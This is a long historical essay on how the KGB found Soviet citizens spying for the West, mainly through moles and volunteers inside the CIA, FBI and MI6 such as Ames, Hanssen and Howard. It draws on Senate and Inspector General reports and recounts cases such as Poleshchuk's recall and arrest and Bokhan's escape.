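# How the KGB caught Western spies by penetrating Western intelligence services

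## The claim and the services it concerns

The KGB was the Soviet Union's intelligence and state security service for most of the Cold War. One of its jobs was to find Soviet officials who secretly reported to Western intelligence, and it found many. According to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Moscow learned of more than twenty American operations around 1985 and 1986, and the CIA's work against the Soviet Union nearly collapsed.

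The claim is that the KGB got its first lead to many of the West's Soviet agents from a mole inside a Western service, not from its own surveillance at home. That surveillance included informers, hidden microphones and men who followed diplomats through the streets. A mole is someone who works inside an intelligence or security service and secretly reports to its opponent. A first lead is the information that first directs suspicion at a particular agent, or at the place where the agent works.

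If the claim holds, the Soviet Union, a closed state, owed its success against spies mainly to names supplied from Washington and London rather than to watching its own people. It would still have needed surveillance to finish a case. The word "many" allows for agents whom surveillance found without help, and for exposures that still have no agreed explanation.

### The KGB and the GRU

The KGB's First Chief Directorate worked abroad. *Intelligence and Counterintelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists page with data as of 1989, describes KGB officers who posed as diplomats, trade officials, journalists, scientists and students. It also gives an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the Soviet citizens in the United States were gathering intelligence. KGB officers posted to Washington were useful to Moscow, but they also attracted the West because they knew valuable secrets and lived within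 reach of American recruiters.

This directorate had a counterintelligence branch, which FAS calls Special Service II in a general overview of the KGB's foreign work. The branch was responsible for penetrating foreign intelligence and security services, and for the security officers who watched Soviet civilians abroad, including correspondents and Aeroflot clerks. So the branch that sought moles inside the CIA was also supposed to notice when a Soviet citizen abroad had switched sides. By the 1980s the directorate's counterintelligence officers belonged to what the KGB called Line KR. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, places the handlers of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, in Line KR.

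The KGB's Second Chief Directorate handled counterintelligence inside the Soviet Union. Six of its departments dealt with foreign embassy staff, and the First Department was responsible for the Americans. According to FAS's *Second Chief Directorate*, that department worked from a five-story building half a mile from the US embassy, with about fifty staff officers and three hundred surveillance officers in the early 1970s. Another department, with a staff of two hundred and some sixteen hundred part-time informants and agents, worked only on tourists. A separate branch guarded armament factories and nuclear research.

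The surveillance officers came from the KGB's Seventh Directorate, which employed some 3,500 professional watchers, according to FAS's *Surveillance Directorate (Seventh Directorate)*. One department followed citizens of the United States and Latin America, another ran the militia guards outside the embassies, and another covered Moscow's hotels, parks, theaters and railway stations. The staffing figure is an outside estimate for a secret organisation and is best read as approximate, but nobody disputes that the surveillance apparatus was very large.

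It also had the advantage of working on home ground. Riehle (2022), in *Russian Intelligence*, treats as an axiom that a counterintelligence service is more capable on territory it controls, and Soldatov, a writer on the Russian services, says the Soviet police state could watch every foreigner in the country. A Soviet official who met a CIA officer in Moscow ran a serious risk of being seen, whether or not a mole knew about him. Surveillance is therefore a reasonable first explanation for the KGB's successes, and the claim holds only in cases that penetration explains better.

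The available evidence is skewed in favour of the claim. Kovacevic (2023), in *An Inside Look at Soviet Counterintelligence in the mid-1950s*, calls the workings of the Second Chief Directorate "very much a mystery" even now, and notes that few of its officers defected compared with those of the First Chief Directorate or of military intelligence. By contrast, American courts, inspectors and Senate committees have documented the moles in detail. A count of cases from the public record will therefore probably overstate how often moles exposed spies and understate how often surveillance did.

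Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, belonged to the armed forces and guarded its independence from the KGB and its predecessors. Riehle recounts that when Moscow merged civilian and military foreign intelligence under one committee in 1947, the GRU refused to share information about its sources and left the next year. But the GRU was not responsible for policing the army for spies. Except for a few years during and after the Second World War, the civilian security service did that, keeping its own sections inside military units as an outside check on their loyalty. A GRU officer who spied for the West, such as Dmitri Polyakov, therefore had to fear the KGB.

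The KGB saw counterintelligence as largely offensive work. Its internal dictionary, which Orleans quotes, defined it in terms of measures "designed to take the offensive against the enemy" and to obtain the enemy's secret plans in advance. Alexander Orlov, a Soviet intelligence officer who fled to the United States in 1938, later listed the infiltration of foreign security and intelligence services among the eight main lines of Soviet intelligence work. Finding spies by penetrating the service that runs them is usually called offensive counterintelligence. The doctrine is little evidence of success, since every large service would like a source in its opponent's headquarters, but it does mean that the KGB had a branch responsible for using such a source when one appeared.

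### The CIA, the FBI and MI6

The CIA ran its Soviet agents through the Soviet and East European Division, a geographic division of its clandestine arm, the Directorate of Operations. The division had its own counterintelligence branch, which checked whether each Soviet source was genuine and whether the KGB might have discovered him. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the head of the branch needed for this work access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. Ames held that post from 1983, which put him where a single traitor could do the agents the most harm.

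The FBI led counterintelligence against the Soviets inside the United States. Its squads in field offices such as Washington and New York followed Soviet officials and tried to recruit some of them. CIA officers who met Soviet diplomats in Washington had to coordinate those contacts with the FBI, and each organisation knew about some of the other's agents.

Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, ran Soviet agents, while the domestic Security Service, MI5, looked for Soviet spies in Britain. The British and the Americans shared much of what they learned. This helped both, but a Soviet officer who trusted only the British also depended on the honesty of CIA officers. When Ames pleaded guilty in 1994, he admitted having betrayed virtually all the Soviet agents known to him, including those of "other American and foreign services".

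### Officers, agents and moles

Intelligence services use the word "agent" more strictly than films and newspapers do. An officer is a staff employee of an intelligence service. The CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* defines an agent as someone who works secretly under a service's direction without being its officer or employee. Jack Downing, who headed the CIA's station in Moscow in the late 1980s, was an officer. Polyakov was both a GRU officer and an agent of the Americans. The FBI calls its own investigators "special agents", which causes confusion, according to the glossary of the espionage museum SPYSCAPE. They are officers under the definitions above.

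Kim Philby, the classic mole, worked for MI6 while reporting to Moscow. He was one of five men recruited from the same Cambridge circle, and their exposure embarrassed British governments for decades. *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Cram, 1993) traces the story through the books written about it. Ames in the CIA and Robert Hanssen in the FBI were the most damaging American counterparts.

A volunteer, or walk-in, offers to spy without being approached first. In 1973 Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, went to the KGB's station in Mexico City with what he said were secrets of American operations in Latin America. The station chief took him for a plant and turned him away, so Agee went to the Cubans, who welcomed him. The Interpreter's *KGB Training Manuals Revealed* retells the episode from the account of Oleg Kalugin, then head of counterintelligence in the First Chief Directorate, who still regretted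 that the KGB had rejected Agee.

The station chief was afraid of a dangle, a false volunteer whom one service sends out so that another will recruit him. Once recruited, the dangle becomes a double agent, controlled by the service that sent him while the other service believes it runs him. Aleksandr Zhomov, an officer of the Second Chief Directorate, was first a dangle and then a double agent. On KGB orders, he offered himself to Downing on a night train in May 1987, and the CIA ran him as a source until 1990, though it had doubts about him throughout. Services sometimes keep a source they suspect, or even know, to be under hostile control, because his reports indicate what the opponent wants them to believe.

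Compartmentation is the practice of limiting each secret to the few people who need it for their work. By April 1990, according to Orleans, only five people at CIA headquarters were allowed to know about the Zhomov case. A short list protects an agent and also helps investigators afterwards. Late in 1985 the CIA was trying to attribute its losses to Edward Lee Howard, a former employee whom it had dismissed in 1983 and who had gone to the KGB. It then checked which agents Howard could have known about. Three of its most important sources, all of whom the Soviets later executed, were not among them, so somebody or something else had given them away.

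### First lead and corroboration

Suppose a mole gives the KGB the name of a colonel in Moscow. Because of this tip, the KGB follows the colonel, searches his flat while he is at work, finds a miniature camera, and arrests him on his way to a meeting. A Soviet court would hear only the evidence from surveillance, since the KGB has every reason to conceal the mole. A historian who reads only the trial record will conclude that surveillance caught the colonel. Surveillance did produce the evidence, but the KGB would not have been following him without the mole's tip.

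Corroboration is the later evidence that turns a suspicion into grounds for arrest and trial. The claim about moles concerns only the first lead, so it could be true even if surveillance supplied nearly all the corroboration. Testing it means asking why the KGB began to look at a particular person when it did.

A service can learn from a good source who a spy is and still lose him if it lacks corroboration and its surveillance is poor. In August 1985 a KGB officer named Vitaly Yurchenko defected and told the CIA about cables he had seen on a former CIA employee with the code name "Robert". The CIA worked out that this was Howard, but the FBI had yet to build a case. Two days after the FBI confronted Howard with the allegation, he slipped past its surveillance and fled the country.

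The fact that a mole named a source does not prove that the mole caused the source's arrest. On June 13, 1985, the KGB broke up a planned meeting between a CIA officer and a Soviet source inside the Soviet Union. On the same day, in Washington, Ames handed over documents that identified that source. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that Howard was presumed to have already enabled the KGB to identify him. If so, Ames's documents could only have confirmed the earlier lead.

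Howard is also hard to classify. He had left the CIA before he betrayed it, so he was not strictly a mole. Yet he sold knowledge he had gained inside the service, and Soviet surveillance played no part in it. His case supports the broader claim that the names came out of Western services, but not the narrower one that they came from people still working there.

Besides a mole or a former insider, a first lead could come from internal surveillance, as when a team following an American diplomat sees him leave a package and waits to see who collects it. It could also come from a technical intercept, since a bugged conversation or a broken cipher can expose an agent. Riehle writes that the KGB hid microphones in the furniture and walls of foreign embassies in Moscow and directed microwaves and lasers at the buildings. A technical leak was the first explanation the CIA considered in 1985. It tested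 its communications late that year and saw no reaction from the KGB, which was some evidence against such a leak, though the KGB might have chosen not to react.

Mistakes can also expose agents. An agent can spend too freely or keep his spy camera in a drawer, and his handlers can be just as careless. In 1976 Ames, then a CIA officer in New York, left a briefcase on the subway on his way to meet a Soviet agent. It held papers that could have identified the man, but the FBI got it back within hours from a Polish émigré who had found it. In October 1963 Aleksandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer, gave an American tourist in Moscow a package of documents on KGB methods to take to the US embassy. Against the CIA's wishes, the embassy returned the papers to the Soviet government, which learned of him without needing a mole or a surveillance team. The KGB soon arrested Cherepanov, and he was dead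 by the following spring.

Finally, there are defectors and informers. A defector has the same kind of knowledge as a mole, but he leaves his service to share it with the other side, so his old colleagues can start repairing the damage as soon as they notice he is gone. Yurchenko, who provided the lead to Howard, was a defector. An informer may be only a neighbour or colleague who reports something odd, but in the Soviet Union such people were hard to separate from the surveillance apparatus because the KGB recruited informers in large numbers. A tip from a recruited workplace informer counts here as internal surveillance. Several of these sources can also point to the same agent within a few weeks, and it may then be impossible to tell which came first.

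A government that ran its own advanced AI program would face a similar problem. Its most valuable secret might be the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, since anyone who copies them has the model. One employee with the right access could pass them to a foreign service. The government could look for that employee by watching its staff, or it could try to learn the name from a source inside the service that recruited him. It is an open question which method would contribute more, and whether the Soviet experience helps answer that.

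## How the KGB obtained sources inside the CIA, the FBI and MI6

Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Edward Lee Howard each offered their services to the KGB for their own reasons, and all three were in touch with it in 1985. The CIA had already dismissed Howard when he volunteered. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged that Ames did more damage to American security than any other spy in the CIA's history, and the Justice Department's Inspector General called Hanssen the most damaging spy in the history of the FBI.

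### Three American volunteers

Ames was short of money. After he separated from his first wife in 1983, he agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take over $33,350 in credit card and other debts. He was also living with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat he had met in Mexico City and planned to marry. Around the turn of 1985 he began to think of selling secrets, though he later admitted that he had overreacted to his debts. His job made selling them easy. The CIA had authorised him to meet Soviet diplomats in Washington, under a false name, to judge whether it might recruit them. His counterintelligence work had also taught him who at the Soviet embassy belonged to the KGB.

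On April 16, 1985, Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and handed the duty officer at the reception desk an envelope addressed to the most senior KGB officer in the building. He asked for Sergey Chuvakhin, the diplomat he was supposed to be assessing. The envelope contained a page from an internal CIA directory with his real name highlighted, a request for $50,000, and a note about two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed that the KGB controlled these people, so Ames thought he was selling Moscow something it already knew. If the CIA was right, the KGB could also use its own files to confirm that the writer was a real insider.

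The KGB answered a month later, on May 15, when one of its officers handed Ames a note in a private room at the embassy. The note accepted his price and proposed Chuvakhin as the go-between. Ames collected $50,000 in cash from Chuvakhin on May 17. On June 13 he gave Chuvakhin copies of documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. He had wrapped five to seven pounds of CIA messages in plastic bags and carried them out of headquarters. CIA officials testified that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive material to the KGB at a single meeting.

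Accounts differ on whether the KGB had promised Ames more money by then. The Senate committee found that it had not, and that it promised him a further $2 million between October and December. But the committee relied heavily on interviews with Ames, whose explanations vary. He told its chairman, Senator Dennis DeConcini, that he had meant the April offer as a one-time deal and could hardly reconstruct why he went on, but he told the FBI that he had left the offer open-ended so that the Soviets would expect more from him. He also recalled being convinced that there was "as much money as I could ever use". He probably expected to profit from the June delivery, even if no one had promised him more money.

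The CIA Inspector General, who investigated the case in 1994, reported that Ames also named the CIA's agents inside the KGB to protect himself. Once he had taken the KGB's money, they were the people best placed to expose him, because any of them might hear about him and tell the Americans. A mole who reasons this way will first betray the agents most valuable to his own service.

Hanssen began earlier and was more careful. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) dates his first approach to the GRU to November 1979, eight months after he joined a Soviet counterintelligence squad in New York. While on duty, he delivered a package to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organisation. He revealed that he worked for the FBI but did not give his name. Over the next year and a half he earned at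 least $21,000, and the most important thing he sold was the identity of a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU. He stopped in the spring of 1981, after his wife found him reading a message from the GRU in their basement.

In October 1985 Hanssen wrote to the KGB's station in Washington. He used the name "Ramon Garcia", did not mention his earlier work for the GRU and refused to tell his handlers who he was. They exchanged packages through dead drops, hidden places where one side leaves something for the other to collect. Within two months he had named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, KGB officers who were the FBI's most significant Soviet sources at the time. Ames had already named both in June. By the end of 1991 the KGB had paid Hanssen at least $500,000 in cash, along with three diamonds.

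His anonymity protected him against defectors, since a KGB officer who changed sides could not have given the Americans his name. But as he grew careless, he handed over FBI inspection reports and other papers that showed he worked for the FBI.

A KGB recruiter would probably have passed Hanssen over, because he had no single obvious grievance or weakness to exploit. He attended mass every day, held strong anti-Communist views and did not drink heavily or gamble. The Inspector General's office concluded that greed, ideology and career disappointment did not fully explain his spying. It pointed instead to low self-esteem, a lifelong fascination with espionage, a wish to feel cleverer than his colleagues, and confidence that nobody would catch him. Investigators reached this explanation long after the event and partly from interviews with Hanssen, so it deserves some caution.

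The CIA hired Howard in 1981 and, to prepare him for a first posting to Moscow, showed him details of its operations there, including information that identified several sources. In 1983 it abruptly dismissed him after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test, and he wanted revenge. The Senate committee believed that he met the KGB in January 1985 and again in May, but the defector Vitaly Yurchenko remembered seeing cables about him in 1984. Either Howard had made contact earlier or Yurchenko had the date slightly wrong.

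The polygraph identified Howard as unsuitable only after the CIA had told him its secrets. The CIA then dismissed him, which left an unreliable trainee angry and still in possession of those secrets. He had far less to sell than Ames because he knew only the Moscow operations the CIA had shown him, and he learned nothing more after 1983.

### Philby and Blake

The two best-known Soviet moles in MI6 acted from conviction. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, when he was a young communist not long out of Cambridge and had no secrets to give. He joined MI6 during the Second World War and by the end of it was running the section that worked against Soviet intelligence. Like Ames's post in the CIA, this gave him access to most of what his service knew about Soviet spies. From 1949 to 1951 he represented MI6 in Washington, where the CIA and the FBI confided in him.

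George Blake was an MI6 officer in Seoul when North Korean troops captured him in 1950. By his own account, he volunteered to work for the Soviets during his captivity, having come to believe in communism. His conversion is open to doubt because he was a prisoner, but he defended it for the rest of his life. After his release he worked for MI6 in London, where he learned of the plan to tap Soviet telephone lines from a tunnel in Berlin. MI6 later posted him to Berlin, where he had access to the names of many British agents.

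Philby's case suggests that a service can recruit believers while they are young and hope that some of them rise, instead of waiting for volunteers. But this takes years, many such recruits never reach a useful post, and it requires a cause that attracts able people in the opponent's country. Soviet communism attracted such people at Cambridge in the 1930s, but it had much less appeal in Washington in the 1980s, and none of the three Americans sold secrets out of belief in it. By then the KGB depended on people who came to it with other motives, and it could pay them.

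### How one person could betray so many agents

Compartmentation gives little protection against people whose job is to check every compartment, as it was in Ames's branch. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), Ames was one of only about forty CIA employees with access to all the agents lost in 1985 and 1986. The FBI had guarded its own cases less closely. When it later tried to list everyone who had known about Motorin and Martynov, it found that the list probably included as many as 250 people in its Washington field office alone.

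These numbers matter even if traitors are very rare. Suppose that one employee in a thousand will at some point sell what he knows, and that each decides independently of the others. If five people know about an agent, the chance that at least one of them will sell is about half a percent. If 250 people know, it is about 22 percent. Nobody has a reliable figure for the true rate, and the example only illustrates how quickly the risk grows with the number of people who know.

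Hanssen began identifying the FBI's Soviet sources while he was still on a criminal squad in New York. He spent hours in the closed file room, which the FBI neither restricted nor monitored, reading about Soviet espionage cases, and he worked out the identities of some of the bureau's most important Soviet sources. The FBI then put him in charge of the New York office's counterintelligence database. In the early 1980s he moved to headquarters, first to the unit that justified the FBI's budget to Congress, so every part of the Intelligence Division had to explain its work to him. He then joined the Soviet Analytical Unit, which had access to the FBI's most sensitive human and technical sources. His work there taught him much of what he sold to the KGB, and when he returned to the unit in 1987 he found its broad access "overwhelmingly attractive".

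Neither the CIA nor the FBI did much to stop people from taking documents out. In the late 1970s the CIA introduced random searches of people leaving its buildings, but it soon gave them up because they were inconvenient. Ames knew the searches had ended when he packed documents into plastic bags. Many of the papers he took were copies that nobody had to account for, and in Rome, where he served from 1986 to 1989, he carried documents out in shopping bags. Hanssen removed original Top Secret documents with individual serial numbers, and no one noticed.

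In his last years at the FBI, Hanssen also made thousands of improper searches on its computer system. He looked for sensitive espionage cases, his own name and address, and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record these searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only when someone had alleged wrongdoing. The FBI did not introduce the system until 1995, so the searches played no part in the losses of 1985 and 1986, for which paper files and a good memory were enough.

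Tighter searches at the door might have stopped Ames from taking out documents, which gave the KGB details and made him more credible. But he could still have remembered the names of ten agents or carried them out on a scrap of paper. Protecting the names would have required giving fewer people access to them or putting someone else in his job.

The CIA had good reasons not to put Ames in charge of Soviet counterintelligence. In 1972 his superiors in Turkey judged him unsuited to field work. In Mexico City from 1981 to 1983, he often drank so much at lunch that he got little done afterwards, and a supervisor asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. Headquarters gave him one counselling session. His new managers in the Soviet and East European Division knew nothing about his drinking when they gave him the job. In the summer of 1984 or 1985, he got so drunk at a softball game between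 the CIA and the FBI that he left behind his badge, some cryptic notes and identity documents in a false name.

Another warning came in February 1985, when the CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive post because he planned to marry Casas, a foreign national. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the head of the Directorate of Operations accepted the advice, but there is no record that anyone acted on it. In a jail interview published with the committee's findings, Ames recalled that the head of the directorate had overruled the recommendation. Ames was still in his post two months later when he went to the embassy. A transfer would have made the June delivery of documents much harder, though he would still have known what he had learned since 1983.

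Ames hardly hid the money the KGB paid him. In 1989 he bought a house in Virginia for $540,000 in cash. A colleague who knew that Ames's wife did not come from a rich family reported him that November, but the inquiry stalled when its only investigator left for a two-month training course. Ames passed a polygraph test in 1991. The examiners had not seen the results of a new background investigation, in which one co-worker had said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy.

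Hanssen faced even fewer checks. In 25 years the FBI never gave him a polygraph or asked him for a detailed statement of his finances, and it reinvestigated his background once, in 1996. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI officer, told a supervisor in Chicago that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the matter. After Hanssen gave sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning, colleagues tried informally to keep secrets from him, but nobody recorded the incident.

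The Senate committee blamed "gross negligence" by individuals and by the CIA as an institution. It described a bureaucracy that tolerated serious misconduct and a directorate that treated officers, once accepted, as members of a club. In 31 years the CIA never officially reprimanded Ames. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI based its internal security on trust and did essentially nothing to deter espionage between 1979 and 2001. Hanssen told his questioners that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of being caught was very high. He said financial disclosure was the measure most likely to have stopped him.

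Some of this is hindsight. Several CIA managers told the CIA Inspector General that Ames's drinking did not stand out in the directorate, where others had worse problems, and the Inspector General accepted that alcohol abuse does not predict espionage. Investigating every heavy drinker as a possible spy would have meant spending most of the effort on loyal people. But Ames's poor record and carelessness with secrets were reason enough to keep him out of the counterintelligence branch, even if nobody suspected him of treason. Hanssen's claim about deterrence is also hard to take at face value, since he chose to run extraordinary risks. He once set up an FBI camera at a place where he was exchanging packages with the GRU.

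### What the KGB contributed

The KGB deserves credit for accepting Ames quickly. Within about a month, it paid him the full amount he asked for, based on a letter whose secrets had little value in themselves. It also offered him a safe way to continue, through lunches with Chuvakhin that the CIA had already approved. Chuvakhin worked for the Soviet Foreign Ministry, not the KGB, so to an observer each meeting would have looked like a CIA officer cultivating a Soviet diplomat. The FBI later counted more than fourteen meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

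The KGB used the same method in Rome, with another Foreign Ministry official. When an officer from Moscow came to see Ames, this official drove Ames into a Soviet compound while Ames crouched in the car with a hat pulled over his face. After Ames returned to Washington in 1989, the KGB stopped meeting him in the United States and switched to dead drops and occasional meetings abroad. By then it had paid him about $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 in Moscow, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with it. Ames said the KGB never pressed him to give up the Rome posting, although he had better access at headquarters.

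The KGB also seems to have told few people about Ames. Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected about three and a half months after Ames volunteered, knew about Howard, but the Senate committee found no sign that he knew about Ames. The CIA chose Ames as one of the three officers who questioned Yurchenko, and sometimes left the two men alone. Ames told the KGB everything Yurchenko said. The KGB warned Howard, at a meeting in Vienna, that an officer who knew about his case was missing.

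Hanssen's experience suggests the same thing but doesn't prove it. In 1993 he complained that the GRU, or military intelligence, was still running false agents whom he had exposed to the KGB years before. If he was right, the KGB may not have told the GRU about them, to avoid questions about how it knew. But the GRU might also have known and kept the cases going on purpose.

The KGB put Ames in danger by quickly arresting the agents he had named, and his handlers told him that they regretted it. His lunches with Chuvakhin were a sensible cover, but a supervisor who read the files could have ended them within a week. By July 1985 Ames had stopped filing proper reports on Chuvakhin. The FBI asked the CIA two or three times for the missing reports, received none and let the matter drop. Senior managers in Ames's division later said that they would have forbidden the meetings had they known of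 them.

### Whether volunteers are luck

An intelligence service cannot control when an officer on the other side falls into debt or develops a grudge. Howard, Ames and Hanssen all approached the KGB within about a year, and nothing in the American investigations suggests that it prompted them. Trying harder would not necessarily have produced the same result. In 1987 the CIA and the FBI began a worldwide effort to recruit Soviet intelligence officers who might explain the American agencies' losses, and expected to pay a high price. By 1994, according to the Senate committee, the effort had achieved relatively little. On this view, the KGB was lucky, and its success in 1985 is weak evidence of skill.

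Luck explains why the volunteers came when they did, but a service can still fail to use a volunteer, as the KGB had failed to use Philip Agee in Mexico City. To make use of volunteers, a service needs officers they can reach and a station chief who will open an unexpected envelope. It has to be able to tell a real insider from a dangle, which is easier if the volunteer offers facts it can check. It also needs permission from headquarters to pay a stranger a large sum. The KGB met all these conditions in Washington in 1985.

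The KGB's reputation also won it at least one source who might have gone elsewhere. Hanssen told investigators that he chose the KGB over the GRU in 1985 because he thought it more professional and more patient, and because it paid better. He had worked for the GRU and had studied both services for the FBI, so he knew them unusually well.

Long-term handling played a limited part in the 1985–86 losses, because Ames and Hanssen named the agents almost at once. To get the names, the KGB mainly had to accept their offers, pay promptly and avoid frightening them away. Ames said that the promise of $2 million "sealed his cooperation", but by the Senate committee's dating he had delivered his most destructive documents months before he heard of it. Hanssen named Motorin and Martynov within two months of his first letter. The KGB's patience kept both men supplying secrets for years afterwards.

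The GRU turned Hanssen away in July 1993. He had broken off contact with the KGB in late 1991, and now approached a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building. He said he was an FBI officer who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia, and held out a package of secrets, which the officer refused. The Russians thought the approach was an American provocation and protested to the US government, and the FBI opened an investigation that could have identified Hanssen. Six years later he wrote to the KGB's successor, the SVR, which paid him $50,000 the following month.

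## How a name became an arrest

Ames and Hanssen gave the KGB in Washington the names of Soviets who were spying for the United States. Some of these agents were abroad, where the KGB had no power to arrest them and they could ask the CIA or the FBI for protection if they sensed danger. The KGB had to get them back to the Soviet Union without alarming them. It also needed evidence it could use at a trial without revealing who had named them.

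Most cases went through similar stages. A mole supplied a name, or details that pointed to one, and the KGB checked them against its own records. Some agents already lived in Moscow, and if an agent was abroad, his superiors brought him home on a pretext. The KGB arrested at least one man as soon as he landed, but it usually watched the suspect first, searched his home, and either caught him in contact with the West or made him confess. A court then tried him in secret.

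### Checking the name

In the spring of 1985 Viktor Cherkashin, who headed counterintelligence at the KGB's Washington station, flew to Moscow to report on Ames in person rather than send a cable, because he feared a leak from inside the KGB. He told the Los Angeles Times for *How KGB Kept Ames' Role Secret* (1997) that he bypassed the head of the American department and went straight to Vladimir Kryuchkov, who led the First Chief Directorate. The FBI noticed that Cherkashin had left the country but could not find out why. His caution protected Ames and reduced the risk that a suspect would hear about the investigation.

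Moles did not always supply a name. The CIA used code names for its agents, such as GTWEIGH for Leonid Poleshchuk, a KGB officer in Nigeria. Ames knew the agents' identities, but a lower-ranking mole might know only a few details about an agent. Suppose he reports that the CIA recruited a Soviet official in a certain African capital in 1983, and that the man went home on leave the following August. Personnel files might show that forty officials served there that year and that only six of them travelled home that August. If only one of the six had seen the secrets that reached the CIA, he would become the KGB's suspect.

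The Soviet state was well placed to make such checks because it controlled foreign travel, and the KGB had its own officers inside other ministries. *Key Soviet officials associated with the TRIANON/TRIGON case* describes the investigation of Aleksandr Ogorodnik, a diplomat who began spying for the CIA in Bogotá and later worked at the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. KGB officers in a special department of the ministry did most of the investigating, under a colonel from the First Chief Directorate. They could probably compare careers and access to documents without telling ordinary diplomats what they were looking for. Ogorodnik killed himself with cyanide in June 1977.

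### Bringing the agent home

The KGB could delay arresting a suspect. *Here's a Red Herring to Chew On*, a 1994 Los Angeles Times opinion article by a former KGB colonel, describes "long-leash" tactics, in which the KGB kept a suspect under surveillance and found plausible excuses to show him fewer secrets. This limited the damage he could do while putting off an arrest that might have prompted Western services to look for a leak.

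The colonel is not reliable on every part of the affair. He thought Ames must have volunteered outside the United States, which is wrong, and he believed the KGB had staged Vitaly Yurchenko's defection, which Cherkashin denies. But the tactic he describes is plausible, and the Americans later used a similar one. After the FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000, it offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and arrested him the following February.

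Home leave gave the KGB a convenient way to recall an agent, because Soviet officials abroad took it regularly and neither the agent nor his handlers had much reason to worry when he left. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes a CIA source, posted to a European country, who went to Moscow on leave in August 1985. The CIA learned in October that he had not returned to his post, and only in December that the Soviets had arrested him. In November 1985 Soviet authorities instead took another source into custody in Europe and brought him back to Moscow.

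### Leonid Poleshchuk

Poleshchuk was the deputy head of the KGB's Lagos station, responsible for counterintelligence. The CIA had recruited him in Nepal in the early 1970s. By one account, he had lost money gambling there, disappeared for about ten years, and then offered to spy again in Nigeria because he wanted to buy an apartment in Moscow.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies* gives the most detailed account of his recall, based on interviews with his son Andrei. In 1985 Andrei was a 23-year-old journalist who lived in his parents' apartment and wanted his own place. Housing in Moscow was very hard to find, even for a KGB officer. In May Andrei received a letter from his father saying that his parents had heard of an apartment they could buy for him, and that his father would take his leave early to complete the purchase.

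The KGB had invented the opportunity. It arranged for a friend and former co-worker of Poleshchuk's wife, Lyudmila, to write to her in Lagos about the apartment. The ruse was clever because Poleshchuk, a counterintelligence officer, would have known what an unexpected order from headquarters could mean. Instead, the news came from a friend and concerned something the family badly wanted, and Poleshchuk himself decided to go home early.

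Poleshchuk asked the CIA for $20,000 to pay for the apartment. The CIA thought it was too risky for him to carry that much cash through the airport, so it promised to leave the money in Moscow inside a fake rock. Neither he nor the CIA knew that the apartment was a trap. Their arrangement may have helped the KGB, because it gave him a reason to collect American money in the city where the KGB could watch him most closely.

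Poleshchuk and his wife had been in Moscow for two weeks when the KGB arrested him. At two in the morning on August 3, Andrei came home from work and found strangers in the apartment. They searched it all night. In the morning they drove Andrei, his mother and his grandmother in separate cars to Lefortovo, a Moscow prison, for questioning. On the first day an interrogator told Andrei only that the charge was espionage.

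The questioning went on for months. Eventually Andrei refused to answer anything more until the KGB told him whom his father had worked for. The interrogators showed him a piece of paper with the words "I met Joe" in his father's handwriting. Poleshchuk had known the CIA officer who recruited him in Nepal as "Joe", so by then he had evidently admitted at least part of what he had done.

A court tried Poleshchuk in June 1986 and sentenced him to death. The KGB allowed his son Andrei one visit after the sentence. Andrei found him thin, pale and obviously ill, and believed his captors had tortured him. The Soviets executed Poleshchuk on July 30, and the KGB told Andrei there would be no grave.

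Accounts differ on how the KGB obtained its proof. In one version, the KGB discovered a CIA officer hiding a package near a Moscow railway station and arrested Poleshchuk when he came to collect it. Poleshchuk's son Andrei says his father never reached the package, and that the man shown collecting it in a Russian television documentary is an actor. Orleans also describes a concentrated KGB disinformation campaign in the 1980s to protect Ames, which is another reason for caution.

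The KGB must have suspected Poleshchuk before there was any package to find. The false offer of an apartment reached Lagos by May, before he had asked the CIA for the money. Even if the KGB did catch him at the hiding place, its surveillance in Moscow could only have corroborated an existing suspicion.

### Where the process broke down

Colonel Sergei Bokhan was the deputy head of the GRU's station in Athens and had spied for the CIA for ten years. On May 21, 1985, his superior tossed him a cable about his 18-year-old son, Alex. According to the cable, Alex was having trouble at his military school in Kiev, and Bokhan should take his leave three months early and go home to deal with it. But Bokhan had telephoned his brother-in-law in Kiev only a few days before and knew that Alex was doing well.

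The recall prompted Bokhan to call an emergency number at the CIA's Athens station, and he met his case officer that night. Within a week the CIA had flown him out of Greece. Time's *Another Return From the Cold* reported that autumn that he had told the Americans about the extent of Soviet infiltration of the Greek military.

The pretext was poor because Bokhan could check it by phoning his family. Poleshchuk would have found it much harder to check from Lagos whether an apartment in Moscow was for sale, and he had good reason to hope that it was. The KGB also had little control over Bokhan in Athens. He assumed that both the KGB and the GRU were watching him, yet he told his wife he was going for a jog, drove around the city for almost an hour to lose anyone following him, and reached his case officer's car.

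After Bokhan fled, the KGB rushed his wife, Alla, back to Moscow and interrogated her at Lefortovo two or three times a week for two years. When she found a job, the KGB called her employer and had her dismissed. She and her daughter did not join Bokhan in the United States until 1991. The threat of such treatment probably made some agents hesitate to flee.

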